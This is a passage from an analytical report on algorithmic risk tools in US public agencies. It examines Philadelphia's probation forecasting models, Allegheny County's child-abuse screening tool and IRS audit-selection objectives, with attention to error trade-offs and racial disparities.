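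Comparing the first model with the third gives a better idea of what the managers would accept. On the same cases, the larger category caught about 68 more serious offenders and wrongly selected about 374 more people, or about 5.5 for each extra offender found. This ratio is rough because the models also differed in their data and variables. But if the managers were content with that tradeoff, they must have thought missing a serious offender was at least five times worse than wrongly placing someone under close supervision.

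An agency that wants to choose its own error ratio could therefore ask its managers how many more people they would supervise closely to find one more serious offender. They can answer that from experience, and the data scientists can convert the answer into a threshold. Barnes insisted to Ritter that balancing the errors is not the statisticians' job. He is right about who should decide, but the managers could decide well only if they correctly understood the number they were shown.

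### Race and zip codes

The murder model used each person's race and the racial make-up and income of their zip code. The three later models left out race. Charles Hoyt, who became head of the department, told Popp (*Black Box Justice*, 2017) that this was a difficult decision because such data improve forecasts, but that ordinary criminal justice records had proved accurate enough.

All three models still used information about neighbourhood. Barnes and Hyatt list average household income and house value by zip code among the variables in the first two, although Popp writes that the working models did away with explicit data on wealth. The third model replaced those variables with the zip code itself, mainly because the census figures were more than ten years old, and zip code became one of its five most important variables. In one area of West Philadelphia, the model rated more than a quarter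 of cases high risk.

Philadelphia is highly segregated, and the criminologist Charles Loeffler told Popp that an address reveals so much about a person's wealth and race that "the information sneaks in". The civil rights lawyer David Rudovsky objected to using arrests, since Black people are arrested more often for drugs in places with more police. Richard Berk, the statistician behind the models, answered that arrests predict better than convictions. This does not answer the objection, because the outcome being predicted is also a charge. If police patrol one area more heavily, its residents are charged more often both before and after the forecast, and the old charges will predict the new ones partly for that reason.

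Berk's broader defence was that leaving out any variable leads to more errors. When Popp questioned the use of a person's address, Berk asked how many extra killings people would accept in exchange for leaving it out. Popp also asks whether it is fair to expose law-abiding people in a high-crime neighbourhood to riskier parolees. When officials planned to keep race out of a separate tool for bail decisions, Berk told City & State PA (2016) that this was a political decision and would cause more errors. The published figures for the murder model allow a rough estimate of the effect of leaving out race. Without it, the share of future murder defendants the model missed would have risen by about two percentage points, or six or seven people out of 322. But flagging those people would have prevented murders only if the supervision worked.

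It is unclear when, or whether, the department removed zip codes from the tool. Hoyt told The Philadelphia Inquirer in September 2017 that the tool no longer used them (*How computers are predicting crime*, 2017), but Popp reported at about the same time that every version had. Perhaps the department dropped them from a version later than the third. Outsiders could not check, because the department refused to give the newspaper a full list of variables or any of its annual assessments. The head of the city's public defenders said she did not know what factors the tool used. Berk was surprised by the secrecy and said there was nothing to hide.

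Officials did get some variables added. The first version of the third model's variable list left out the age at which a person first offended as a juvenile, the number of serious charges in the current case and any earlier charges for sexual offences, because they hardly improved the forecasts. The leadership considered such variables "politically necessary" to defend the model to others in the justice system, so the researchers added them. Weak variables do little harm to a random forest's accuracy, so this change was easier to agree to than removing a strong variable, such as zip code, would have been.

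### Errors by race

Barnes and Hyatt report errors by risk category, by model and over eight years of follow-up, but not by race. Using one error-cost ratio for everyone does not determine how errors are distributed across groups. For example, if the third model had the same precision and recall in two groups with base rates of 12% and 6%, its false positive rates would be about 14% and 6%. That gap matters much more for people under supervision than equal recall, which Los Angeles considered for its offers of help.

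The only public hint about race comes from two trials the department ran. About 72% of participants were Black in the trial for people newly rated high risk, compared with about 48% in the trial for people rated low risk. This difference is weak evidence about errors because the trials used different models, the first included only men, and the second took place in only two parts of the city. But it does suggest that comparing errors by race was worthwhile.

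Barnes defended the tool's fairness on other grounds, telling Ritter that two people with the same data get the same score, whereas an officer might dislike someone and call them in more often. That consistency is an advantage over officers' discretion, but a consistent rule can still wrongly select one group far more often than another. Berk later worked on ways to give Black and white people the same false positive rate, and in 2017 he and colleagues published a paper on the conflicts between kinds of fairness. There is no public sign that the department adopted any such fairness constraint.

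### What lighter and closer supervision did

The managers weighed the two errors against each other without evidence of how supervision affects people on probation. The department and the university tested those effects in two randomised trials, one with low-risk probationers and one with high-risk probationers.

The first trial ran in 2007 and 2008, before the three-category models, and is described in *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, a profile in CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations. Researchers used a modified version of the murder model to find people unlikely to commit a serious offence, then randomly assigned 800 to lighter supervision and 759 to the usual supervision. Lighter supervision meant one office visit and one phone call every six months, with about 400 people per officer. Contacts fell by about 45%. Over the following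 year, the two groups did not differ significantly in rearrest, return to jail, or the number and seriousness of new offences. A trial of this size could miss a difference of a few percentage points, but it gave the department reasonable grounds for spending much less time on these people.

The second trial included 832 men whom the model had newly rated high risk between May 2010 and April 2011. It assigned 447 to intensive supervision and 385 to standard probation. The intensive group had to report weekly and take monthly drug tests. Their officers were meant to have no more than 50 cases each, make home visits and pursue every breach of the rules. The results below cover the first year and come from CrimeSolutions and from Hyatt and Barnes (2015), *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime*.

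| Outcome within a year | Intensive | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new offence | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Absconded | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| In the local jail at least once | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Hearing for breaking supervision rules | 29% | 12.4% |

The difference in new charges has a 95% margin of error of nearly seven points either way, so intensive supervision may have had a modest benefit, though none appeared for violent or serious offences taken separately. The other three differences are large and statistically significant. For every eight men on intensive supervision, about one more went to jail. Men in jail have fewer chances to offend, so the lack of any visible drop in new charges is even more discouraging.

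This undermines the assumption behind the original ten-to-one ratio, that wrongly selecting someone wastes little more than an officer's time. Most people the models rated high risk had no serious charge in the next two years, so many of the extra jail stays were probably served by men the model had misclassified.

The other side of the ratio changes too, because the harm of missing a serious offender is the crime that closer supervision would have prevented. If supervision prevents only one serious crime in ten, finding the offender is worth a tenth as much as it would be if supervision prevented them all. The same reasoning applies to Berk's question about homicides. Judging by these two trials, the forecasts were most useful for deciding whom to leave alone. Hyatt and Barnes concluded that treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, might be a better use of the effort put into intensive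 supervision.

### The tool since then

Weekly reporting continued after the trial. The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom or Takes It Away* (2020) describes Darnell Gates, who left jail in 2018 and had to visit a probation office every week because the algorithm had rated him high risk. The department later cut his visits to every two weeks, then every month, without telling him why. He learned about the algorithm only when the reporter told him. By then, Berk said that none of his Philadelphia algorithms used zip codes.

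The ratings may also have affected who stayed in jail. A former probation officer said in an affidavit for a lawsuit by the public defenders that when police arrested someone the algorithm had rated high risk, the probation office automatically told the jail not to release them. A county spokesman denied this and said that supervisors reviewed every such order. Berk told The New York Times that he had designed the algorithm for one decision and that "the warranty doesn't apply anymore" if someone uses it for another. If the officer was right, a false positive could keep a person in jail before trial, a consequence no one had asked the managers to weigh when they set their ratio.

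## Allegheny County: fairness in screening child-abuse reports

The human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which later worked on the rental-assistance model, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. A high score from the tool makes it more likely that a caseworker will visit a family's home to find out whether a child is in danger. The visit may protect the child, or it may bring weeks of official attention that the family did not need. The effect of a high score is therefore less clear than in Philadelphia, where probation managers knew it would burden someone, or in Los Angeles, where attorneys believed it would bring help.

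### From a phone call to an investigation

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges child abuse as the law defines it. County staff decide whether to investigate other reports of maltreatment, which mostly allege neglect. These discretionary reports made up 85% of the 93,650 studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

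A call screener writes down the allegation and searches a county database for everyone named in the report. The database links child-welfare records with those of the courts, the jail and other services. The screener then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends what to do, and a supervisor makes the decision.

The score ranks children by the probability that a court will remove them from home within two years if the county investigates. The model calculates it from the linked records and uses nothing from the allegation itself. It scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score.

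Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes rules under which some scores set a default for whether the county investigates a report. A score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the home puts the report under a "high-risk protocol". The screener sees that label instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. For a score of 1 to 12 with no child under seven, the default is not to investigate. The caseworker who investigates never sees the score.

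Before 2016, screeners could look up the same records but had little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not check whether they used them. By the tool's scores, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

### Protection or intrusion?

To use the Fairness Tree, the county would have to decide whether being selected for investigation helps people or hurts them. An investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information and must finish within 60 days. The family may then get services it wanted or services it has to accept. About 9% of investigated discretionary reports led to a child's removal within three months. Parents and children in the same home may also have opposite interests in the visit.

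According to the tool's documentation, an investigation can harm a family, but it can also be a benefit if families need one to get better services (quoted in Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*).

The county therefore has to compare, across groups, how often it misses children at risk and how often it visits families needlessly. The term "false positive" is doubtful here, because an investigation may have been justified even if no child was removed.

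### What to predict

The county asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. According to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), the project settled on the hotline in mid-2015 as the most promising and ethical place for a predictive model.

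They say they chose foster placement as the label because it is a recorded event that roughly indicates severe maltreatment, and because call screeners do not decide it. If the model predicted something the screeners controlled, a high score could lead them to produce the outcome it predicted.

But other people do decide on placement, and they may be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The label also exists only for families the county investigated, so the researchers could train and test the model on 46,503 of the original 76,964 records.

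The tool's first version also included a model that predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county closed the case. Screeners saw the higher of the two models' scores. County leaders never supported this additional model, and a county review found that it was a poor guide to whether a report deserved investigation, since people report families again for many reasons. The tool's second version, introduced in late 2018, dropped it. Officials therefore changed what the tool predicted, a bigger intervention than in Philadelphia, where officials had added a few variables.

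### Race and the cut-off

The county and its researchers left race out of the model, but screeners can often still see it in the database or hear it from the caller. The model also uses records of jail, court and child-welfare contact, which is more common in some racial groups than others. The model's second version stopped using receipt of public benefits and added birth records.

In the first version, scores of 18 and above triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though supervisors could override this if they documented their reasons. The cut-off was meant to capture the riskiest 15% of calls. During a rebuild that began in 2017, the project team decided to lower the cut-off to 16, to capture the riskiest 25%, but the current rules again start at 18. The county says its leadership drove changes to these rules, with input from frontline staff and the county's own data analysis.

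The published test results show roughly what the lower cut-off would have meant. Of 1,000 investigated children, about 130 were later placed in foster care. One of the rebuilt models would have flagged 250 of the 1,000, including about 75 of those later placed. It would have missed the other 55 and flagged about 175 children who were not placed. Chouldechova and colleagues write that they did not explicitly consider the costs of different trade-offs, and they mention nothing like the error-cost ratio that Philadelphia's managers chose.

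### The ethics review and the public meetings

The county commissioned an ethics review from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, and published a written response to it. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Dare and Gambrill judged the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The county calls the review independent, although a member of the tool's development team also worked at the University of Auckland.

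The researchers later found that they had overstated the first model's accuracy. They had split the data at random, so siblings from one report could appear in both the training and the test data, and they had chosen the variables using all the data. They say that finding these mistakes earlier would not have changed whether or how the county used the tool. They may be right, since even a less accurate model could improve on unaided screeners, but the mistakes weakened evidence that was central to the ethical case.

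The county also sought views from the community, including at six meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) criticises these meetings for leaving the community little to decide. Presenters explained that the tool would use only data the county already owned, which addresses a worry about privacy but gives families no say in what the tool predicts or where the cut-off is set. The county's process evaluation lists staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders, but not parents whom the county had investigated.

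Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later held discussions with 35 people, including parents, attorneys and social workers. Participants feared wider surveillance and entrenched racism, wanted affected families to have more say, and thought the money would do more good if it went directly to families. The county replied in its 2024 review that these concerns "did not appear justified" and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of shrinking racial gaps. The point about evidence is fair, but that evidence cannot settle how to spend the money or who should take part in decisions. Other researchers have asked parents and social workers directly about fairness measures, for example in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021).

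### Accuracy and calibration by race

In 2016 Erin Dalton, now the department's director, enlisted the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova to check the tool for bias, Nature reported. Chouldechova and her coauthors, several of whom had built the tool, tested a close copy of the first model and possible replacements on 14,417 records they had kept out of the training data.

In pairs of children where only one was later placed in foster care, the copy gave that child the higher score about 74% of the time, and the best replacement did so 80% of the time. Neither figure is high enough to leave the decision to the model. The researchers ruled that out anyway, because the model cannot account for an injury that a caller has just described.

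The same score corresponded to different removal rates for Black and white children. Among children with the top score of 20, courts later removed 50% of the Black children but only 30% of the white children. A white child with a score of 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child with a score of 18. Measured by removals, the model therefore overstated the risk for white children relative to Black children, the opposite of what many critics would expect. One of the replacement models, a random forest, was also miscalibrated at the top of the scale.

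There are two possible explanations. The Black children may have been in more danger than their scores suggested, in which case the county should raise those scores. Or caseworkers and courts may have removed Black children more readily in similar circumstances, in which case raising the scores would build that bias into the tool. Checking calibration can't distinguish between these explanations because the check counts every removal as correct. The researchers were considering adjusting the scores separately by race, which would have raised the same legal problem as using different thresholds for each race.

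The researchers also found that if the tool flagged the riskiest 25%, mixed-race children would have a significantly higher false positive rate than other groups. They warn that people might conclude the county was over-investigating these children's families. Some conflict between the measures was unavoidable because placement rates differ by race. The researchers leave open which trade-offs are worth making. They saw no strong sign of bias by poverty or sex.

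Staff often departed from the score. Supervisors overrode nearly one in four mandatory investigations, and some did so much more often than others. The county also investigated more than a quarter of the reports with the lowest scores. Testing the scores alone therefore could not show whether the county's decisions were fair.

### The racial gap with and without the tool

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made with the tool's help to those the tool would have made alone. For the tool's decisions, they assumed the county would investigate every report scoring 15 or above and close the rest. They measured the gap between the share of Black children and the share of white children investigated. Equal shares are called statistical parity.

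| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The researchers also observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. They concluded that staff reduced the gap by considering the whole report and allowing for information that was unavailable to the tool.

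Rittenhouse and colleagues instead studied how the gap changed after the county introduced the tool. They used 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019 and scored the earlier ones retrospectively with the third version of the model.

| Outcome | Black–white gap before | Change after the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, among reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
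| Investigated, among scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

For removals, they compared discretionary reports with the abuse reports that the county always investigates. If something else had changed how courts treated Black and white families, it should have affected both kinds of report. The estimate in the last row is the least certain of the four because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

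The two papers' results are compatible, although the papers seem to disagree about whether the tool is the problem or the remedy. Both find that the gap in investigations narrowed after the tool was introduced, from about 11 points to 9 in one paper and 7.6 in the other. Cheng and colleagues add that the gap would have been wider if the tool had decided alone.

The default investigations are a likely reason that staff using the tool had a smaller gap than either staff or the tool alone. Suppose staff would investigate 70% of high-scoring reports about Black children and 60% of those about white children. If the default leads them to investigate half of the reports they would have closed, the shares rise to 85% and 80%, and the gap halves. For lower scores, staff still rely on the allegation and their own judgement. Consistent with this, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap shrank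 most among high-scoring reports, and that this reduction lasted. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then widened again.

The studies differ on which families the change affected. In Cheng and colleagues' data, investigation rates rose for both Black and white children after the county adopted the tool, and rose more for white children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' longer series, the unadjusted rate fell by about four percentage points for reports involving Black children and hardly changed for white children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found a slight fall for Black children and a slight rise for white children. The gap can narrow by the same amount whether the county visits fewer Black families or more white families, but the results for those families are very different.

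### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Cheng and colleagues counted each child in each report, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports and classed a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child. The studies also covered different periods and used different scores. The hypothetical policy used the first version of the tool, including the model for repeat reports that the county later abandoned.

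The 20-point gap depends heavily on these choices. Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 because it would have led to about as many investigations as the county carried out, but it also gave nearly the widest gap of any cut-off from 10 up. Staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off the researchers tried. According to county documentation they quote, however, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children had scored 15 or above by the end of 2017, a gap of only eight points. A fault had given some reports the wrong score until December 2017, and Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores. The fault probably does not explain the whole difference between the two gaps, because Rittenhouse and colleagues say it affected only a small fraction of reports.

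The county objected to Cheng and colleagues' data as well. Its staff said one identifier sometimes merged several children into one, and they recommended other files and steps. The researchers repeated their analysis with the county's data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) and reported that their main finding held.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the tool-only comparison purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The county gave a similar answer to the writer Virginia Eubanks and said her account of the tool contained "numerous inaccuracies". But the comparison is useful to any agency thinking of giving its staff less discretion, and Allegheny County itself had considered extending default investigations to a quarter of reports.

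Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, two of the three researchers who wrote the favourable evaluation, built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a company that does such work. They disclose these ties. The county's 2024 review, which says the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities", relied on a draft of the evaluation. The draft put the reduction in the racial gap at 83% among high scores and 73% in removals. The published figures are 65% and 48%.

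Stanford researchers under contract to the county also found a smaller gap in investigations after it began using the tool. But their first evaluation, as Cheng and colleagues summarise it, suggested that racial differences in decision accuracy might have grown.

### Did narrower gaps mean better decisions?

A gap between groups can be justified if children in one group are in more danger, and closing it can harm children if the county then overlooks real cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of mistake. They counted a missed case when the county closed a report and a child entered foster care within six months, and a needless investigation when the county investigated but no child was removed in that time.

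| Share of all discretionary reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, Black children | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Missed, white children | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Needless investigation, Black children | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Needless investigation, white children | 37.0% | 35.6% |

The paper calls these figures false negative and false positive rates, but the denominator is all reports in the group, so the lower two rows show false positives as a share of all reports. Both kinds of mistake became less common for both groups. A general trend is less likely to explain these declines, because the share without a removal rose among mandatory abuse reports, which the tool could not affect.

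Missed cases fell by 33 per 10,000 reports for white children (22%) and 32 per 10,000 for Black children (11%). The paper interprets the larger percentage fall for white children as a sign that the tool mainly brought high-risk white children into investigations, but the percentages are weak support for this because the absolute falls are almost identical.

For scores of 18 to 20, investigations without a removal became more common, as expected from the default. The authors argue that these families may have benefited from services at home. If the families did not benefit, the county reduced missed cases partly by imposing more fruitless investigations on those with the longest official histories.

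All these studies begin after someone has reported a family to the county. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of the reports in the study involve a Black child. Even if the county investigated the same share of reports for each group, it would investigate Black families far more often relative to their population.

### The critique of the tool's design

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Gerchick, Jegede, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that the tool's technical design contains policy decisions. It objects to using records that can mark a family indefinitely, such as a parent's past contact with the jail or mental health services, and to how the tool combines predictions about individual children into one household score.

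Other evidence supports taking the second objection seriously. The screener sees only the highest score in a household, so each additional child raises the chance of a high score. If every child independently had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or above, a family with three children would face a 39% chance of a default investigation. The real effect must be smaller, since siblings share most of their records. But reports involving Black children tend to name more children, so the rule could widen the racial gap without using race. The rule may also help explain why 29.3% of the children in Cheng and colleagues' data were flagged for mandatory investigation, although the cut-off was meant to capture the riskiest 15% of calls.

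The scale is another such decision. Each of the 20 scores covers 5% of the distribution of predicted risk, so two children who both score 19 can differ more in risk than one who scores 6 and one who scores 10. Chouldechova and colleagues admit that choosing this scale "was not a principled decision".

Rittenhouse and colleagues' results do not refute this critique, because the tool could improve on the county's earlier decisions and still have a wider racial gap than a version with a different household rule.

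### Later versions, federal scrutiny and other counties

The county has used the third version since July 2019, and its website still describes the tool as part of its screening process. In 2023 the US Justice Department began looking into complaints about disability. Families feared that diagnoses in Medicaid and mental health records were raising scores without any evidence of maltreatment, according to CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*. Neither the department nor the county seems to have announced an outcome, and the studies of racial gaps don't help assess the complaints. Oregon stopped using a screening algorithm and California dropped plans for one, partly because of concerns about race.

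*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, January 2026) examines how caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, used a similar tool from the same Auckland centre. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with access to a score and some without. Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment, ignored mid-range scores and explained away the rest, often by saying that the model put too much weight on a family's past. A score changed the decision in only two cases, both times because it was high.

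Douglas County's staff could disregard any score, whereas Allegheny's need a supervisor to override a high-risk default. This probably explains much of the difference in impact, and Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without such a default may have different effects. Still, Allegheny's screeners did not simply follow the tool, because when the fault produced wrong scores, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones they saw.

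Two randomised trials elsewhere give stronger causal evidence than the before-and-after comparisons from Allegheny. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access to a score appeared to reduce the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children in Larimer County, Colorado, but the estimate is imprecise because only 4% of the children involved were Black. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, more of the highest-risk children received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

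Researchers have not yet settled whether investigations help families in Allegheny County. Rittenhouse and colleagues are studying children at the high-risk cut-off to find out.

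## The US tax agency: choosing what an audit model should look for

Allegheny County dropped one of its screening models after deciding that it predicted the wrong thing. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, faces a similar choice on a much larger scale. It audits about one in 200 individual tax returns, so it has to decide which errors to prioritize. Some taxpayers hide income and others claim benefits they are not entitled to, and the mix of errors differs by race and income.

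An audit is a burden even for someone who has made no mistake. Answering one by mail takes about 30 hours on average, and the IRS often holds back the refund until the audit is over.

### Outside research with official help

Two studies by a group based largely at Stanford University examine what an audit model should look for. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compares audits across incomes, and *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares them by race. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) calls the race study a collaboration with the Treasury, the IRS's parent department. The Treasury supplied anonymised records, its economists handled the steps that required names, and IRS and Treasury staff were among the study's authors.

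Even so, this was closer to outside research with official cooperation than to the joint design work in Los Angeles. The group wanted to improve audits with machine learning and to know whether the existing process was biased, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. The researchers chose which objectives to compare, and they built their own models because the IRS keeps the details of its selection methods confidential. IRS leaders decided separately what to change.

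### Estimating race from names and addresses

Tax returns do not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. The calculation starts from the national share of Black people, about 12%, or odds of 0.136. If a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname three times as common, and living in their block group four times as common, the odds rise by a factor of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. This brings the odds to about 3.3, a probability of 77%.

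This multiplication assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group. That is not quite true, since relatives share surnames and often live near each other. The researchers tested the estimates against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. If they had labelled everyone with at least a 50% estimated probability of being Black as Black, they would have found 68% of Black taxpayers, and 35% of the people they labelled would not have been Black.

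They therefore kept the probabilities and calculated the racial gap in two ways that tend to err in opposite directions. Suppose two areas have 1,000 taxpayers each, 80% of them Black in the first and 20% in the second. In both, the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, so its overall audit rate is 2.6% in the first area and 1.4% in the second.

- **Averaging** counts each person in the first area as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 2.36% and 1.64%, a gap of only 0.72 points instead of 2, because it mixes the two groups' audits.
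- **Fitting a line** uses the fact that the audit rate rises by 1.2 points when the Black share rises by 60. Extended from 0% to 100%, the line gives the correct gap of 2 points. But if poverty adds 0.3 points to everyone's audit rate in the first area, the line gives 2.5 points when the true gap is 2.18.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. Second, among people of the same race, audit rates rise with that probability. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data for taxpayers as a whole.

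For 2014 returns, averaging gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9. Fitting a line gives 1.71% and 0.36%, a ratio of 4.7. This puts the gap between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Using the self-reported race of North Carolina voters, the researchers found a gap of 0.84 points, or 1.28 after reweighting the sample to resemble the country. Both figures fall within the national range, which makes the result fairly convincing even though the guesses about each person's race are poor.

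### The earned income tax credit

Most of the gap arises among people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The credit is refundable, so the government pays claimants any amount above the tax they owe. To count towards the credit, a child must be related to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year.

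Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often than others, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. This difference among claimants accounts for 70% to 73% of the total gap in the researchers' preferred calculation, and between 32% and 83% in other calculations.

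About three quarters of the audited claimants were audited through a programme whose software selects returns without human review or the use of race. Elzayn and colleagues therefore looked for the cause of the racial disparity in what the software was designed to detect.

### Three objectives select different people

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of three invented returns.

| Problem with the return | Chance of an error | Tax at stake | Credit at stake | Expected tax | Expected credit |
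|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mistake in expenses | 98% | $400 | $100 | $392 | $98 |
| Child who lived elsewhere | 90% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Hidden business income | 60% | $20,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $1,800 |

Three models could all be accurate and still select different tax returns. A model that looks for any underreporting selects the return with the mistake in expenses, one that looks for the most dollars selects the return with hidden income, and one that looks for wrongly claimed credits selects the return claiming a child who lived elsewhere.

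To compare objectives on real returns, the researchers needed data on errors in returns that the IRS would not normally audit. They used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 of taxpayers the IRS had randomly selected for research. They trained models on the EITC claimants in this sample and selected the top 1.45%, the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants. The audit rates below come from the averaging method. Fitting a line instead gives the same pattern with larger gaps.

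| How claimants are selected | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Underreporting found per year | Audit cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given | not given |
| Most wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Most underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |

The credit model produces audit rates close to the IRS's actual ones, which fits official descriptions of the main selection programme as a search for ineligible credit claims. The dollar model finds almost 80% more underreported tax and reverses the racial gap, auditing non-Black claimants at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants.

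The reversal happens because the maximum credit limits how much anyone can overclaim, while hidden income has no such limit. Of the returns the dollar model selected, 84% underreported business income and only 4% wrongly claimed a dependant. For the credit model, the shares were 31% and 33%. Wrongly claimed dependants were more common among Black claimants (27%, against 16% of others), while the people hiding the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. The researchers suggest that rules about family relationships contribute to the gap in dependant claims, since someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

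Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts than other claimants, but the very largest amounts were disproportionately on non-Black claimants' returns. Because the agency audits so few returns, a model that predicts underreported dollars selects mainly from the returns with those largest amounts. Neither objective produces equal audit rates, so an agency that wanted equal rates would have to combine objectives or add another rule.

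The researchers also trained models to predict only whether a claimant had underreported by more than $100. Compared with the dollar model, this shifted audits towards Black claimants, but the same change to the credit model shifted audits away from them. The January 2023 draft of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* was more definite, finding that minimising the "no-change rate" (the share of audits that find nothing significant, also called the false discovery rate) raised Black audit rates. This matters in practice because the IRS uses the no-change rate as one of four objectives when planning audits of refundable credits, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

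### Costs and prediction errors

The dollar model costs ten times as much because 93% of the returns it selects have substantial business income, compared with 3% for the credit model. An EITC audit of such a return costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with about $23 for a return with little or no business income. Switching to the dollar model would still find about $15 of underreported tax for each extra dollar spent, though the IRS would not collect all of it. Finding enough auditors who can examine business accounts is a harder problem than the cost. If the IRS kept its present small share of business audits, the dollar model would select more Black claimants than the table shows, but still fewer than the IRS actually selected.

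The choice of objective explains only part of the gap. Even with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed the most credit, the IRS would have audited 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others, a smaller gap than the actual one. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. The IRS's indicator for wrongly claimed children had a false positive rate of 5% for Black claimants and 3% for others. This may be because the birth records the indicator uses lacked the father's details for 54% of Black claimants' returns and 37% of others'.

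This suggests a way to reduce the gap while keeping the credit objective. When Elzayn and colleagues removed six variables strongly associated with race from their credit model, the model performed about as well and the gap was substantially smaller. They could not test this change on the IRS's own model.

### Fairness across incomes

Black and colleagues considered vertical equity, the principle that a tax system should account appropriately for differences in people's circumstances. In the random audits, people with higher incomes were more likely to underreport, and the top tenth underreported the largest amounts on average. Officials might therefore want audit rates to rise with income. In 2014, however, the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than almost any other group with an income below $1 million.

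The researchers simulated audits of 0.644% of all taxpayers, the average rate for 2010 to 2014. The first model in the table resembles the IRS's traditional method. The others are random forests, the type of model used in Philadelphia.

| Model and objective | Revenue | No-change rate | Audit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, any underreporting | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $210 million |
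| Random forest, any underreporting | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| The same, trained for equal recall | $0.7 billion | 12.4% | $150 million |
| The same, trained for equal recall and false positive rates | $0.5 billion | 13.6% | $150 million |
| The same, with audit rates that never fall as income rises | $3.0 billion | 4.0% | $100 million |
| Random forest, most dollars | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $500 million |

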